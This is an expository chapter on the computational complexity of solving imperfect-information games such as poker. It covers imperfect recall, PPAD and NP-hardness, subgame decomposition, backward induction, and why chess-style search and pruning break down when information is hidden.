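The sequence form requires perfect recall. The condition on x at an information set refers to "the sequence leading there", but a forgetful player may have arrived by several sequences. In the penalty shoot-out, the shooter's second choice can follow either left or right. If we give the four possible pairs of choices separate variables, the program allows the second choice to depend on the first, which is impossible for a shooter who has forgotten it. To rule this out for behaviour strategies, we would have to require the probability of going left the second time to be the same after both first choices. That constraint equates ratios of variables, so it isn't linear.

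A better choice of variables is unlikely to fix this. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that deciding whether a forgetful player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems. Koller and Megiddo also showed that a forgetful player's best behaviour strategy may require irrational probabilities, whereas a solvable linear program with rational data always has a rational optimal solution.

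Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, describe a game by von Stengel and Forges that shows where the hardness comes from. The game is built from a logical formula of n clauses, each with three statements, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Chance picks a clause at random, and the player picks one of its statements. The player then forgets everything except which variable the statement was about, and sets that variable to true or false. The player wins 1 if this makes the chosen statement true and 0 otherwise.

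A player who remembers the clause can always win by making it true. A player who forgets it must give a variable the same value whichever clause it came from, so a pure strategy fixes one assignment of values to all the variables. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the player can win every time. If none does, every pure strategy fails on at least one clause, and the player wins at most 1 − 1/n on average. Randomising doesn't help, since the player faces only chance. Computing the game's value therefore determines whether the formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-hard problem.

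A team of players who cannot share their private cards, such as partners in bridge, is mathematically equivalent to a single forgetful player. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is even harder when both sides are forgetful. Computing the best mixed strategy is then among the hardest problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it got instant answers to NP questions, and computing the best behaviour strategy is probably harder. The paper also converts each such game into an equivalent game with perfect recall. The new game may be exponentially larger, but the increase depends on how much information the players can forget, so the method is practical when they forget little.

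### Why randomising makes the problem easier

With hidden information, the best pure strategy is harder to find than the best mixed one, even though it contains no probabilities. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos prove in *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information* that finding the best payoff a pure strategy can guarantee is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are quick to check), even if only the initial deal is hidden.

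One of their proofs uses a game on a network of points joined by lines. Chance picks a line and shows it only to player 1, who then names a point. Player 2 sees the point and guesses the line. Player 1 wins 1 if the point is on the line and player 2 guesses wrong, and 0 otherwise.

If player 1 uses a pure strategy, player 2 can learn which lines lead to each point and always guess the same line for that point. Player 2 then guesses exactly one line correctly for each point that player 1 uses, so player 1 should use as few points as possible while still touching every line. Finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

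With a triangle, player 1 needs two of the three points, so player 2 catches two lines out of three and player 1 wins 1/3 on average. If player 1 tosses a coin to choose between the two ends of the line, each point leaves player 2 with two equally likely lines, and player 1 wins 1/2 on average. Randomising also simplifies the computation, because player 1 now chooses how often to use each point instead of whether to use it, and a linear program can find the best frequencies.

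### The hardness result that applies to other games

The often-mentioned result that Nash equilibria are intractable to compute concerns games that are not zero-sum. Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of a general payoff table is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games in which the payoffs need not add up to a constant.

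PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution must exist because a path must have an end. We are given the start of a path through an enormous network and a rule for finding the next step, and we have to find an end of a path. Following the path always works, but it can take exponentially many steps. An algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964 finds an equilibrium this way, and it also proves that one exists. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and researchers generally doubt that it can be solved in polynomial time.

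In an equilibrium, each of a player's pure strategies either has probability zero or does as well as the player's best one. This condition isn't linear in a general game, but in a two-player zero-sum game duality lets us replace it with a single linear equation, u = v, between the values of the two players' linear programs. That is why linear programming works for these games. Other methods can still be slow: von Stengel notes that the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponential time on some specially constructed zero-sum games.

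Both conditions, two players and zero-sum payoffs, are necessary. Adding a bystander turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game, as with the crossroads game, so three-player zero-sum games are PPAD-hard too.

PPAD-hardness is also different from NP-hardness. Asking whether an equilibrium exists can't be NP-hard in any useful sense, since the answer is always yes. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that finding certain kinds of equilibrium is NP-hard, such as one that gives the two players the largest total payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same total, so this difficulty does not arise.

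### Games described by their rules

So far, the input has been the game tree, which grows exponentially with the length of play. The rules of chess or poker take up a page or two, so complexity theorists also ask how the running time grows with the size of the rules. Their results concern families of games that can be made larger and larger, such as checkers on an n × n board.

The answers use standard classes of problems. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time, and 2EXP those it can solve in doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. NEXP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in exponential time. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is in the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. In the table, a game of limited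 length lasts at most a polynomial number of moves.

| Question | Both players see everything | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| Limited length: what can player 1 guarantee? | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |
| Limited length: what can player 1 guarantee with a pure strategy? | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Unlimited length: who can force a win? | EXP-complete | 2EXP-complete |

When both players see everything, a program can evaluate one line of play, keep only the result and reuse the memory for the next line, so polynomial memory is enough for a game of limited length. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) credit a 1981 paper by Ashok Chandra and colleagues with showing that PSPACE corresponds to such games.

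We can solve a game with hidden information by writing out the whole tree and solving its linear program, but this takes exponential time. In the worst case, we cannot find the exact value much faster. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* covers payoff tables that are too big to write down but whose entries a small circuit can compute. Finding the exact value of such a table was already known to be EXP-hard. Each table is also a hidden-information game with short rules, in which player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column without seeing it. Some problems provably can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can find the exact value of every game of this kind. This is a stronger result than NP-hardness, which rules out such an algorithm only if P ≠ NP, an unproven assumption.

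Approximating the value is easier. The same work shows that estimating the value of such a table to within a fixed error is complete for promise-S₂P, a class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. But this result requires each row and column to have a short name. In a poker game described by its rules, a pure strategy must specify an action at exponentially many information sets, so the result does not apply.

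The NEXP result, from Li and colleagues' 2025 paper, holds for games with both chance and hidden information in which player 1 must use a pure strategy. One of their proofs uses the problem of tiling a grid so that neighbouring tiles match. Chance picks a cell, player 1 sees it and places a tile there, and player 2, who has seen neither the cell nor the tile, names two neighbouring cells and a tile for each. Player 1 loses half a point if the two named tiles clash and player 1 placed one of them in the cell named for it. If player 1 follows a correct tiling, two clashing tiles can't both belong to it, so player 2 can win on at most one of the two cells. If the tiling has a mistake, player 2 can name two cells that clash and win on both. Finding player 1's best pure strategy therefore means finding out whether a correct tiling exists, and the grid is exponentially larger than the description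 of the game.

For games of unlimited length, *Constraint Logic* lists two-player games without hidden information as EXP-complete. Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, showed that deciding the outcome of the hardest games with hidden information is complete for doubly exponential time. Doubly exponential time is provably more powerful than exponential time, so hidden information makes the worst case harder for these games. For games of limited length, the same conclusion depends on the widespread but unproven belief that EXP is larger than PSPACE. Team games with hidden information are harder still, and *Constraint Logic* lists those of unlimited length as undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them all.

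*Blindfold Games are Harder than Games with Perfect Information* (Jones, 1977) compares two versions of a game in which players move a single token around a network. Polynomial time is enough to analyse the ordinary version, but the blindfold version needs polynomial space, which is probably much more demanding.

None of these results applies to a single game of fixed size. Limit hold'em has one particular tree, and a large enough computer could solve it with the 1994 linear program. The practical obstacle is the size of that tree.

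### How large poker is

Heads-up limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. The linear program needs at least one variable or constraint for each of them. Storing one eight-byte number for each would take about 2.5 petabytes, not counting the payoffs or the working memory that standard linear programming algorithms need. If the running time grew only as the square of the number of information sets, solving the program would take about 10²⁹ steps, or more than 3,000 years on a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second.

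By comparison, Koller and Pfeffer expected to solve trees with hundreds of thousands of positions in the near future, and thought it unlikely that anyone would solve full-scale poker completely. The team that Burch describes solved the limit game two decades later, but with an iterative method that approaches an equilibrium through repeated play, without building the linear program.

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of chips they have, which adds many more branches at each decision. The two-player version researchers commonly use has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write down a complete strategy for this game, even if they already knew the equilibrium.

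## Solving a game from the end backwards, and why hidden information prevents it

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, several hundred times as many as heads-up limit hold'em, which has about 9 × 10¹⁷ positions grouped into 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. Yet Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved checkers in 2007, and nobody solved the poker game until 2015. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, explain that a program can cut a game like checkers into pieces, solve each piece separately, and combine the answers into an equilibrium of the whole game. This doesn't work in poker because the pieces depend on one another.

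### When both players see everything

Suppose player 1's card in the bluffing game lies face up, so player 2 sees it before replying to a bet. Both players always know the exact position, so we can solve the game by working backwards from the last decisions.

- If player 1 bets with the king, player 2 can fold, which gives player 1 one chip, or call, which gives player 1 two. Player 2 folds, so this position is worth 1 to player 1.
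- If player 1 bets with the jack, folding gives player 1 one chip and calling costs player 1 two. Player 2 calls, so this position is worth −2.
- With the jack, player 1 can check for −1, or bet and reach the position worth −2. Player 1 checks, so holding the jack is worth −1.
- The two cards are equally likely, so the game is worth (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

This procedure is called backward induction. Textbooks often credit it to Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. Programmers know the version for two-player zero-sum games as the minimax algorithm.

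The method works because a single number summarises everything below a position. Once we know that a bet with the jack is worth −2, nothing that happened earlier can change that value. Player 2 knows exactly where play stands, and the payoffs from there on are the same whether player 1 bets the jack often, rarely or by mistake. As Schmid points out, the calculation therefore doesn't require knowing how the players act further up the tree.

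Neither player needs to randomise, because at each step one player chooses among fixed numbers. If two moves lead to positions with the same number, the moves are equally good for each player, and the position above gets that number whichever move we pick.

We can turn this into a proof that an equilibrium exists. Suppose that player 1 can guarantee the number at each position one move later, and that player 2 can hold player 1 to it. Then the player to move can go to whichever of these positions is best for them and follow the strategy for it, and neither player can do better from the current position. Repeating the argument up to the root gives an equilibrium in pure strategies. For games with perfect information, this existence proof is also a method for computing an equilibrium, unlike Loomis's proof.

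Solving backwards gives an equilibrium that is optimal in every subgame, including those the players never reach. For example, player 2 would still call if player 1 bet the jack by mistake. Schmid uses this property to explain when repeated best responses succeed. In the bluffing game with the card hidden, players who keep switching to a best response can cycle forever. With perfect information, they reach an equilibrium if each new best response is also optimal in every subgame. The last decisions then become optimal after the first switch, those just above them after the next, and so on up to the root.

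Backward induction also needs little memory. Burch describes a game of eight moves with two options each. The first five moves form a trunk of 31 positions, and below it are 32 subgames of 15 positions each. A program can solve the subgames one at a time, keeping only the value of each, and solve a subgame again if play reaches it. Cutting a game of S positions half-way down leaves pieces of roughly √S positions, and a program that keeps cutting the pieces needs memory only in proportion to the length of the game. Chess programs also save time by estimating the values of deeper subgames instead of solving them.

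### Randomising is not the obstacle

In the bluffing game, good play is random when the card is hidden and predictable when it is face up. Backward induction can handle random play, however, so the need to randomise does not explain why we can't work backwards when the card is hidden. Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, recall that Richard Bellman set out the principle of backward induction for a single decision-maker in the 1950s, and that Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work applies it to two opponents who move at the same time.

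In Shapley's stochastic games, both players see the current state and choose actions simultaneously. The state and their actions determine a payoff and the probability of each possible next state.

Two players play two rounds of matching pennies. In each round they show heads or tails at the same moment, and player 2 pays player 1 one chip if the sides match and nothing if they differ. If both show tails in the first round, a match in the second round pays two chips.

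We solve the second round first. At the ordinary stake, both players should show heads half the time, and the round is worth 1/2. At the double stake it is worth 1. Adding these values to the first-round payoffs gives a table for the first round.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Player 1 shows tails | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

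In the equilibrium of this table, both players show heads with probability 3/5, and the value of the game is 11/10. We needed only three 2×2 tables to find it. The matrix form of the whole game is 32×32, because a complete plan names a first choice and a second choice after each of the four possible first rounds.

This works because, when the second round starts, both players know everything that has happened. Only the stake from the first round affects how they should play the second, and both can see it. Each state still has a single value, but finding it now takes a small linear program instead of a comparison.

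Shapley's games need not have a last round, as long as every step has some chance of ending the game. Suppose two heads pay one chip and give an even chance of another round, two tails pay one chip and end the game, and different sides pay nothing and end the game. If the game is worth v, then v is also the value of a table with 1 + v/2 for two heads, 1 for two tails and 0 elsewhere. We can find v by starting with a guess, putting it into the table, and using the table's value as the next guess. A guess of 0 gives 1/2, then 5/9, or about 0.556, then 0.561, and the numbers settle at about 0.562. Each step allows for one more possible round, and distant rounds matter less because the game has probably ended before them.

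By Burch's test, simultaneous moves count as hidden information, so some games with hidden information can be solved backwards. Streufert (2023), in *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game*, works out where the method applies. The method uses subgames in the traditional sense, which start from a single position and share no information set with the rest of the tree. It uses the value at each starting position to find the value at the one before it.

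One of Streufert's examples is the fable of the child who cried wolf. The town hears a cry and can't tell whether a wolf has come. A wolf attack ends the game that day, so once a new day begins, everyone knows the last cry was false. Each day therefore starts a new subgame, and we can work back from one day to the previous one. But if the only subgame starts at the root of the tree, we can't work backwards and have to solve the whole game at once.

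### Positions that cannot be solved one at a time

In the bluffing game, the root is the only starting point because player 2 can't tell a bet with the jack from a bet with the king.

If we ignore this and solve each position separately, we get the face-up solution, in which player 2 calls the jack and folds to the king. Player 2 can't follow this plan, because it requires two different replies at one information set. The face-up solution also gives the game a value of 0, but its true value is 1/3.

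To cut a game with hidden information into pieces, Burch and colleagues redefined subgames. Their subgames can start from many positions at once. If a subgame contains a position, it must also contain every position that can follow it and every position that either player could confuse with it. The rule covers the player who is waiting as well as the player to move, because otherwise a cut could separate two positions that the waiting player can't yet tell apart. The positions before the cut form the trunk.

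After this change, the bluffing game does have a smaller subgame. It starts after player 1 bets, and it has two starting positions, one for each card. Player 1's decision with the jack is in the trunk.

A player may be unsure which of a few positions they are in, while the subgame contains many. Kuhn poker's three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, can be dealt in six ways. Let J/Q stand for the deal in which player 1 has the jack and player 2 the queen. Suppose we cut the game just after the deal and want a subgame that contains J/Q.

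- Player 1 can't tell J/Q from J/K, so J/K must be in it.
- Player 2 can't tell J/K from Q/K.
- Player 1 can't tell Q/K from Q/J.
- Player 2 can't tell Q/J from K/J.
- Player 1 can't tell K/J from K/Q.

All six deals therefore belong to one subgame, even though each player, having seen one card, considers only two of them possible. If player 1 has the jack, player 1 knows the deal is not Q/K. But player 2 with the king doesn't know that, and player 2's reply to a bet depends on what player 1 would do with the queen.

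Moves that both players see do split the game into subgames. After player 1's first action in Kuhn poker, there is one subgame for a bet and another for a pass, each with all six deals. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) notes that in poker generally, the bets so far and the shared cards identify a subgame. Even in the last round of Texas hold'em, with all five shared cards face up, player 1 could hold any of 1,081 pairs of cards and player 2 any of 990 pairs from the remaining cards, so the subgame has more than a million possible starting positions.

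### Subgames without a value of their own

We would now like to solve this piece and pass its value up to the trunk. In the bluffing game, this means finding player 2's best reply to a bet. If player 2 folds, they lose one chip. Their expected loss from calling depends on how likely player 1 is to hold the jack, which depends on b, the probability that player 1 bluffs with it. Player 1 bets with every king, so a bet is a bluff with probability b/(1 + b).

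| Bluffing rate b | Chance that a bet is a bluff | Player 1's average if player 2 folds | Player 1's average if player 2 calls | Worth of the subgame to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Calling is better than folding only if b is more than 1/3. Player 2 decides last, but we can't solve that decision first, because it depends on a choice player 1 made in the trunk. We can't solve player 1's choice first either, because the best bluffing rate depends on how player 2 replies.

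*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) calls this the backward dependence problem and shows that it doesn't require opponents. Two partners win if they choose the same side of a coin, and the second partner chooses without seeing the first one's choice. If the first chooses heads with probability p, the second can win with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. We can't calculate the value of the second partner's position without knowing p, even though only one decision remains.

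To turn a subgame with N starting positions into a game that we can solve, we need the probability of each starting position. These probabilities add up to 1, so Burch counts N − 1 unknowns. A chess subgame has one starting position and so no unknowns, which is why a chess program can ignore how the position was reached. The bluffing game's subgame has two starting positions and so one unknown.

With only one unknown, we can still work backwards if we pass up a function of b instead of a number. Player 1's average over the whole game is the average from checked jacks plus the average from bets. If b is at most 1/3, player 2 does best to fold, and the total is

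−(1 − b)/2 + (1 + b)/2 = b.

If b is more than 1/3, player 2 calls, and the total is

−(1 − b)/2 + (1 − b) = (1 − b)/2.

The total rises until b = 1/3 and falls after that, so player 1 should bluff with one jack in three, and the value of the game is 1/3.

This calculation treats the game as if player 1 announced the bluffing rate, though not the card, before player 2 replied. Researchers do the same in larger games by treating the public belief state as the position. This state is the probability distribution over all hidden situations, given what everyone has seen and the players' known strategies. Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues showed in 2013 that the approach works fully for partners. If the first partner announces "heads", the second chooses heads, and they win every time. Opponents, however, have no reason to keep to the strategies they announce.

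### The right bluffing rate with the wrong reply

The backward calculation gave us player 1's strategy, but we also need one for player 2. At b = 1/3, player 2 loses an average of one chip whether they fold or call, so every reply is a best response, and the solver can return any of them.

As we saw earlier, "always call" lets a player 1 who never bluffs earn 1/2 instead of 1/3, and "always fold" lets player 1 earn even more. Only a calling rate of 2/3 holds player 1 to 1/3, but the calculation gives no reason to choose that rate over any other.

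In chess we could break ties however we liked, because two tied moves are worth the same to the opponent. Here, player 2's tied moves are worth different amounts to player 1, who can see the card. If player 2 folds, player 1 gets 1 with either card. If player 2 calls, player 1 gets −2 with the jack and 2 with the king. With three kings to every jack, calling also gives player 1 an average of 1, so player 2 is indifferent. But if player 2 always calls, player 1 gets −2 by bluffing with the jack and −1 by checking, so player 1 stops bluffing, and the three-to-one odds that produced the tie no longer hold.

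Such ties are common because an equilibrium strategy mixes only equally good actions at any information set that play can reach. A solver that looks only for best responses will therefore find a tie wherever the mixing probabilities matter.

Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs*, explain why the problem does not arise in games with simultaneous moves. In those games, each backward step finds an equilibrium between two players, which gives the right mixture for both. When players take turns, only one player chooses at the last step, and some pure choice always attains the maximum or minimum over that player's options. In Kuhn poker that choice is wrong when player 1 passes with the queen and player 2 bets, because equilibrium play requires player 1 to call between one third and two thirds of the time.

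Burch and colleagues illustrate the same failure with rock-paper-scissors, drawn as a tree in which player 1 picks first. In equilibrium, player 1 makes each choice a third of the time. Always playing rock breaks even against that strategy, so a solver that holds player 1's strategy fixed can return "always rock" as player 2's strategy. But player 2 then loses every time if player 1 switches to paper.

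*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of matching pennies in which player 1 wins 1 if both players show heads, 2 if both show tails and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads two times in three, and player 1 wins 2/3 on average. Player 2 moves first, in secret. If player 1 assumes that player 2 follows the equilibrium, every strategy earns 2/3 on average, including always showing tails. But if player 1 always shows tails, player 2 can always show heads, and player 1 wins nothing.

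In both examples the assumed probabilities were exactly right for equilibrium play, so a better estimate of the opponent's strategy would not have helped. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) attributes the danger to assuming that the opponent followed any fixed strategy in the past. An opponent who can change an earlier choice can exploit a reply that was good only against the old one.

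Sokota and colleagues call this the non-correspondence problem, because an equilibrium of the game with announced strategies may not correspond to an equilibrium of the original. They compare the announced game with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader publicly commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In a two-player zero-sum game, the leader's strategy is an equilibrium strategy, but the follower's usually isn't. Player 1 is the leader in the bluffing game, which is why we got the bluffing rate right and the calling rate wrong.

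The error can be as large as the payoffs allow. In an example from the same paper, player 1 secretly decides whether a game of matching pennies will be fair or rigged. Player 2 then either leaves, and nobody wins anything, or picks heads or tails. If player 2 stays, player 1 picks heads or tails without seeing player 2's pick. Player 1 always wins one chip in a rigged game. In a fair game, player 2 wins one chip if the sides match, and player 1 wins one if they differ. Player 2's only equilibrium strategy is to leave, because player 1 could always rig the game.

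Now suppose the players have to announce their strategies as they go. Player 1 announces a fair game. Player 2 then announces that they will choose heads or tails with equal probability, and player 1 announces heads, which does as well as tails against that strategy. Each player averages 0. Neither can gain by announcing something else, because player 2 would leave a rigged game, and player 1 would pick the opposite side if player 2 favoured one. These announcements are therefore an equilibrium of the announced game.

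In the original game, the same strategies can each lose a chip every time, which is the most any strategy in this game can lose. Player 2 never leaves, so a player 1 who always rigs the game wins a chip every time. Player 1 always plays fair and picks heads, so a player 2 who always picks heads wins a chip every time.

Sokota and colleagues also tested the problem numerically, on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoffs double if either player picks scissors. As their solver ran on the announced game, the exploitability of its strategies in that game fell towards zero. The same strategies remained highly exploitable in the original game, because the second player's strategy never settled on the equilibrium. Adding a small reward for randomness, which makes the equilibrium unique, removed the mismatch.

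### A branch that player 2 never sees

The subgame alone doesn't determine how often player 2 should call. The correct rate depends on player 1's choice between bluffing and checking with the jack. If player 2 calls with probability c, a bluff earns player 1 an average of (1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c, while checking earns −1. Player 1 is willing to sometimes bluff and sometimes check only if these payoffs are equal, so c = 2/3.

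Let s be the payoff for checking the jack. Setting 1 − 3c equal to s gives

c = (1 − s)/3,

which is a probability as long as s is between −2 and 1. If s rises from −1 to 0, so that checking the jack costs nothing, the correct calling rate falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Bluffing is now less tempting compared with checking, so player 2 doesn't need to call as often to discourage it.

Yet player 2 faces the same situation after a bet in both games. The payoffs are unchanged, and player 1's equilibrium bluffing rate is still 1/3, which makes player 2 indifferent between calling and folding, so a bet is still a bluff one time in four. The games differ only in what happens when player 1 checks, and player 2 has no decision to make then. But if player 2 kept the old calling rate of 2/3, player 1 could earn 5/6 by never bluffing, while the new game is worth only 2/3.

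Brown and Sandholm make the same point with a game they call Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal chance, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns an average of $0.50 if it landed heads and costs an average of $0.50 if tails. If player 1 plays instead, player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 sells with heads and plays with tails, for an average of $0.75. If player 2 always guesses tails, player 1 plays with heads and sells with tails, for an average of $0.25. The best strategy for player 2 is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Player 1 then gains $0.50 by playing with heads and loses $0.50 by playing with tails, the same as by selling, and averages $0.

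Swapping the two selling prices makes tails the lucky side, and player 2 should then guess heads three quarters of the time. The guessing subgame is identical in both versions, and player 2 reaches it only if player 1 does not sell. But if player 2 kept guessing heads a quarter of the time, player 1 would sell tails and play heads, and player 2 would lose $0.50 on average.

A chess player can ignore the moves that the opponent turned down, because the position on the board is the same whatever the alternatives were. With hidden information, the alternatives affect which cards the opponent would bring into the subgame. Player 2 has to choose a reply that doesn't make it profitable for the opponent to bring in different cards, which requires knowing what the opponent could have earned with each card outside the subgame.

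### Working backwards over whole plans

A backward recursion can take all this into account, but it needs a much larger description of the players' position in the game. Escudie and colleagues (2025) say that a translation into a game with no hidden states must preserve the payoff of every pair of strategies, the correspondence between equilibria, and the limits on what each player knows. They argue that earlier translations of zero-sum games failed to preserve at least one of these, and they construct one that preserves all three. Its states record the plans the players have chosen so far, including what each would have done with cards they don't hold.

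The 2026 paper by Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye adapts this idea to games in which players take turns, such as poker. We build one player's strategy stage by stage. At each stage, we assume that the opponent can see the strategy so far, but not the cards or the results of random draws, and can revise their own strategy back to the start of the game.

In the bluffing game, this means choosing player 2's calling rate c while leaving player 1 free to respond with any bluffing rate. This is player 2's linear program from the payoff table, and its solution is again c = 2/3. The calculation includes the payoff for checking the jack because player 1 can still check instead of bluffing. We find player 1's strategy by repeating the process with the roles reversed.

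An extended version of the paper's algorithm converged to the expected equilibrium behaviour in Kuhn poker. Longer games are difficult because the states are so large. A central planner who keeps track of both players' plans needs a probability for every combination of hidden state and past observations and actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the game.

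## What goes wrong when chess-style planning is used anyway

Chess is far too large for programs to work backwards through the whole game, so they skip moves that can't affect the result, estimate how good a position is instead of playing it out, and spend most of their time on promising lines. Programmers have tried the same shortcuts on games with hidden cards. They have also tried guessing the hidden cards and planning as if everyone could see them. All these shortcuts rely on each position having a value of its own.

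### Skipping moves that cannot matter

Alpha-beta pruning is the standard way to avoid searching a whole tree. Suppose player 1's card in the bluffing game lies face up and is a jack. Checking is worth −1 to player 1. We then look at betting and first try a call as the reply, which gives player 1 −2. Player 2 can call, so betting is worth at most −2, and we can reject it without finding out what happens if player 2 folds. If we had tried folding first, we would have got 1 and still needed to look at the call.

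Chess-style search can skip most of the tree in a long game. If the players alternate for d moves with b options each time, the tree has N = bᵈ endings. A proof that player 1 can guarantee some payoff needs one good move at each of player 1's positions and every reply by player 2. Only player 2's half of the moves multiplies the number of endings, so the proof covers about √N of them. Proving that player 2 can hold player 1 to the same payoff takes another √N. With ten options and eight moves, the tree has 100 million endings, and the two proofs together need about 20,000. Alpha-beta search visits a number of positions proportional to √N if it always tries the best move first.

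The visited part of the tree is a certificate, meaning anyone can use it to check the answer without looking at the rest. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) extends the idea to hidden information. Its certificate consists of an explored part of the tree, upper and lower bounds on the payoffs in every unexplored branch, and a pair of strategies. The bounds must be tight enough to show that neither player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy.

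In the bluffing game, alpha-beta pruning skipped the branch where player 2 folds to a bluff, but that branch affects the game's value when the card is hidden. Suppose we know only that no ending pays more than two chips either way. If the card is face up, the game is worth 0 whether the missing payoff is −2 or 2, because player 2 can call the jack anyway. If the card is hidden, the game is worth 0 when the missing payoff is −2 and 3/8 when it is 2, because player 2 can't fold only to kings.

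Some games with hidden information still have small certificates. In a payoff table, each player can get within ε of an equilibrium by mixing a small number of rows or columns, roughly the logarithm of the number available divided by ε². The certificate then contains only those rows and columns, which is not much more than √N entries. Certifying an exact equilibrium may require the whole table, because in some tables every equilibrium uses every row and column.

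Open games and payoff tables both have approximate certificates of size about √N, but Zhang and Sandholm show that some games in between do not. Their example is T rounds of matching pennies, each worth 1/T of a point. After each round, player 2 learns what player 1 showed, but player 1 doesn't learn what player 2 showed. Any certificate for this game has size at least proportional to N raised to a power that approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so a good approximation needs nearly the whole tree.

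A 20-round game shows roughly why. Suppose player 1 tries to save work by picking at random from a list of 1,024 sequences of heads and tails. This choice contains only as much randomness as ten coin tosses, so player 2, who sees the earlier rounds, can predict at least 15 of the 20 on average, compared with ten against someone who tosses a coin every time. To avoid this, player 1 has to use a large share of the million or so possible sequences, and the certificate has to cover every way player 2 might respond to each of them.

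Most games that people play are not this bad. Zhang and Sandholm search for certificates by solving the explored part of a game twice, once with the unexplored payoffs at their lower bounds and once at their upper bounds. They then explore the branches that the players would reach if each assumed the most favorable payoffs within those bounds, and stop when no unexplored branches would be reached. One of their test games was Goofspiel, in which the players bid numbered cards for prizes. With six cards each and open bids, the tree had about two million positions and the smallest certificate they found had 4,438, or 0.2%. With secret bids, it had 171,343, or 8.5%. In a small poker game with no limit on the number of raises, the tree was infinite, but the search never had to go past 12 raises in a row.

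Pruning is still possible with hidden information, but it saves less and is harder to do well. Even when the whole tree is available, finding a certificate close to the smallest possible size is NP-hard. With perfect information, a variant of alpha-beta search finds the smallest certificate in time proportional to the size of the tree.

### Scoring positions part-way down

A chess program can't search to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and scores the positions it has reached. Schmid traces this approach to 1950, when Alan Turing had a chess procedure that looked two moves ahead and Claude Shannon wrote about how to score the positions where a search stops. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at chess and Go, also combined search with scoring.

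A program with more accurate scores has to search less. With perfect information and exact scores, it could play perfectly by looking one move ahead and picking the move with the best score.

This fails in the bluffing game. Suppose we stop the search just after player 1's decision and score each position by its equilibrium value, which assumes that player 2 calls two bets in three. At that calling rate, checking the jack and betting it both score −1. Player 1 should bluff with one jack in three, but every bluffing rate gets the same score, including never bluffing and always bluffing, which each have an exploitability of 1/3.

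The equilibrium scores are accurate, but they are calculated as if player 2 will keep calling two bets in three whatever player 1 does. Recalculating them each time player 1 changes strategy doesn't fix this, because the players then go through the same cycle of best responses as before.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, make the same point with a version of rock-paper-scissors where payoffs double if either player picks scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20% of the time. Each of player 1's choices then has an expected value of 0. A search that stops after player 1's choice has only these three zeros to work with, which are not enough to determine the equilibrium probabilities.

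They also measured how much chess-style planning weakens play in practice, using a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round and is small enough for a computer to find exact best responses. Player 1 opened by betting three quarters of the pot, but player 2's precomputed strategy only covered bets of half the pot and the full pot. Player 2 could treat the bet as one of those two sizes, or search to the end of the first betting round and give each position there a single score. The search was more exploitable than the rounding. It became much less exploitable when the opponent could choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand, which gave each position several scores. With 16 scores per position, the search did almost as well as a strategy that had allowed for the bet from the start.

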